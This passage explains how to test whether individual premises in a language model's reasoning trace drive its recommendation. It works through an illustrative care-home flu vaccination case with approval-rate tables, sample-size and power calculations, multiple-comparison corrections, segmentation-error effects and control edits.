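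| Warrant written into the trace | Staff can work elsewhere (invented) | City runs every home nearby (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Way out required, first wording | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Way out required, second wording | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| More lives saved than taken | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Without a written warrant, the approval rate falls by 0.28 when staff lose their way out. The model therefore doesn't consistently apply the rule about saving more lives than the treatment takes. It may apply the way-out rule in only some runs, or treat a way out as one consideration among several. The two wordings give nearly the same results, which suggests that the model responds to the rule rather than the phrasing. If they had differed by 0.20, the researcher could not have attributed the results to the rule.

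### How many runs the test needs

A real trace might contain 20 premises, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, re-analyses a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction.

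At a threshold of 0.0025, a difference has to be about 3.02 standard errors from zero. For approval rates near 0.5 and 100 runs of each version (each "arm" of the experiment), the smallest difference that stands out is

3.02 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.21

Even a true difference of 0.21 would pass only about half the time, because chance makes the measured difference smaller as often as it makes it larger. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out this kind of calculation for comparisons between models. For two approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ that differ by *d*, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

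*n* = (3.02 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a difference of 0.10 between rates near 0.5, *n* is 14.9 × 0.50 / 0.01, or about 750. Testing 20 premises against a shared baseline would take 21 × 750 = 15,750 continuations. Testing all 190 pairs of those premises would take another 142,500.

To run fewer tests, the researcher can use the argument graph to remove all the premises for one benefit at once, along with any other reasons that could replace them. If the approval rate changes little, there is less need to test those premises separately. The group should not include objections, because removing reasons on both sides could leave the approval rate unchanged even if all of them mattered.

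A less strict correction also helps when several premises matter. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the *p*-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the edit had no effect) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, and so on up to 0.05. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false, whereas dividing the threshold limits the chance of any false finding.

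Running one trace more times does not show whether a premise matters in other traces. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* distinguishes variation due to the choice of questions from variation that remains once the questions are fixed. The 750 runs here reduce only the uncertainty about one care-home trace. To learn whether the premise about saving lives affects the model's vaccination advice in general, the researcher would need many traces and should treat all the runs of one trace as a group.

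### What segmentation errors do to an effect

The calculation assumes that the researcher edits the right unit every time. Suppose an automatic program picks the right unit in 70% of traces, and editing a wrong unit does nothing. If the premise has a true effect of 0.30, the average effect across the traces is

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.21

With 100 runs per arm and the corrected threshold, the chance of detecting the effect falls from about 90% to about 50%. The researcher would need about twice as many runs to make up for the errors, because the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, and 1/0.70² ≈ 2.

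Segmentation errors affect joint removals more because the program has to identify both units correctly. If it finds each of the two benefits 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds both in 49% of traces. The joint drop then shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.24, including the small drops from traces in which the program finds only one benefit. Poor segmentation can therefore make an experiment miss the convergent reasons it was designed to find.

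Dividing the measured 0.21 by 0.70 gives the true effect of 0.30 only if removing the wrong units has no effect. In the care-home trace, a program meant to remove a supporting reason might remove the objection instead, which could raise the approval rate. If such mistakes raised it by 0.10 on average, the measured effect would be 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.18.

### Controls

As a control for the undercutter, the researcher inserts the irrelevant sentence "Nobody has checked whether the boilers are still under guarantee" at the same point. If this lowers the approval rate from 0.78 to 0.70, and the undercutter lowered it to 0.52, then only 0.18 of the undercutter's total effect of 0.26 comes from its relevance to the argument. With 100 runs per arm, a difference of 0.18 would not pass the corrected threshold. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 210 runs per arm.

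Deleting a step also requires a comparison. *ICE* (2026), a method for checking explanations of model behaviour, compares the parts that an explanation picks out with randomly chosen parts. In a preliminary extension to reasoning traces, it either deletes steps or keeps only a subset. The care-home trace is too short for random deletions to be harmless, but a longer trace would contain remarks such as "let me check again", and the researcher could delete one similar in length and position to the step being tested. The researcher could also replace the step with filler of the same length, as *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* does with "Let me think..." and extra dots. This removes the content without shortening the trace.

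A paraphrase tests whether the model responds to meaning or wording. The researcher changes "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu" to "Staff who have had the vaccine transmit flu less often". If the approval rate stays near 0.78 with the paraphrase but falls to 0.20 with the opposite claim, the change in meaning probably explains the drop. If the paraphrase also lowered the rate, to 0.40, the model might be reacting to text it would not have written. Someone should check that the paraphrase hasn't made the claim stronger or weaker, since "rarely transmit flu" would be a different premise.

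Finally, the researcher repeats the test with a second segmentation, using the sentence that the ten program runs divided differently. Suppose deleting all of "Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere" leaves the approval rate at 0.79, while deleting only "but they can work elsewhere" lowers it to 0.58. Someone who tested only whole sentences would conclude that this one had no influence, and would miss that the recommendation depends on having an answer to the objection. Both measurements can be correct, because deleting the whole sentence also removes the objection.
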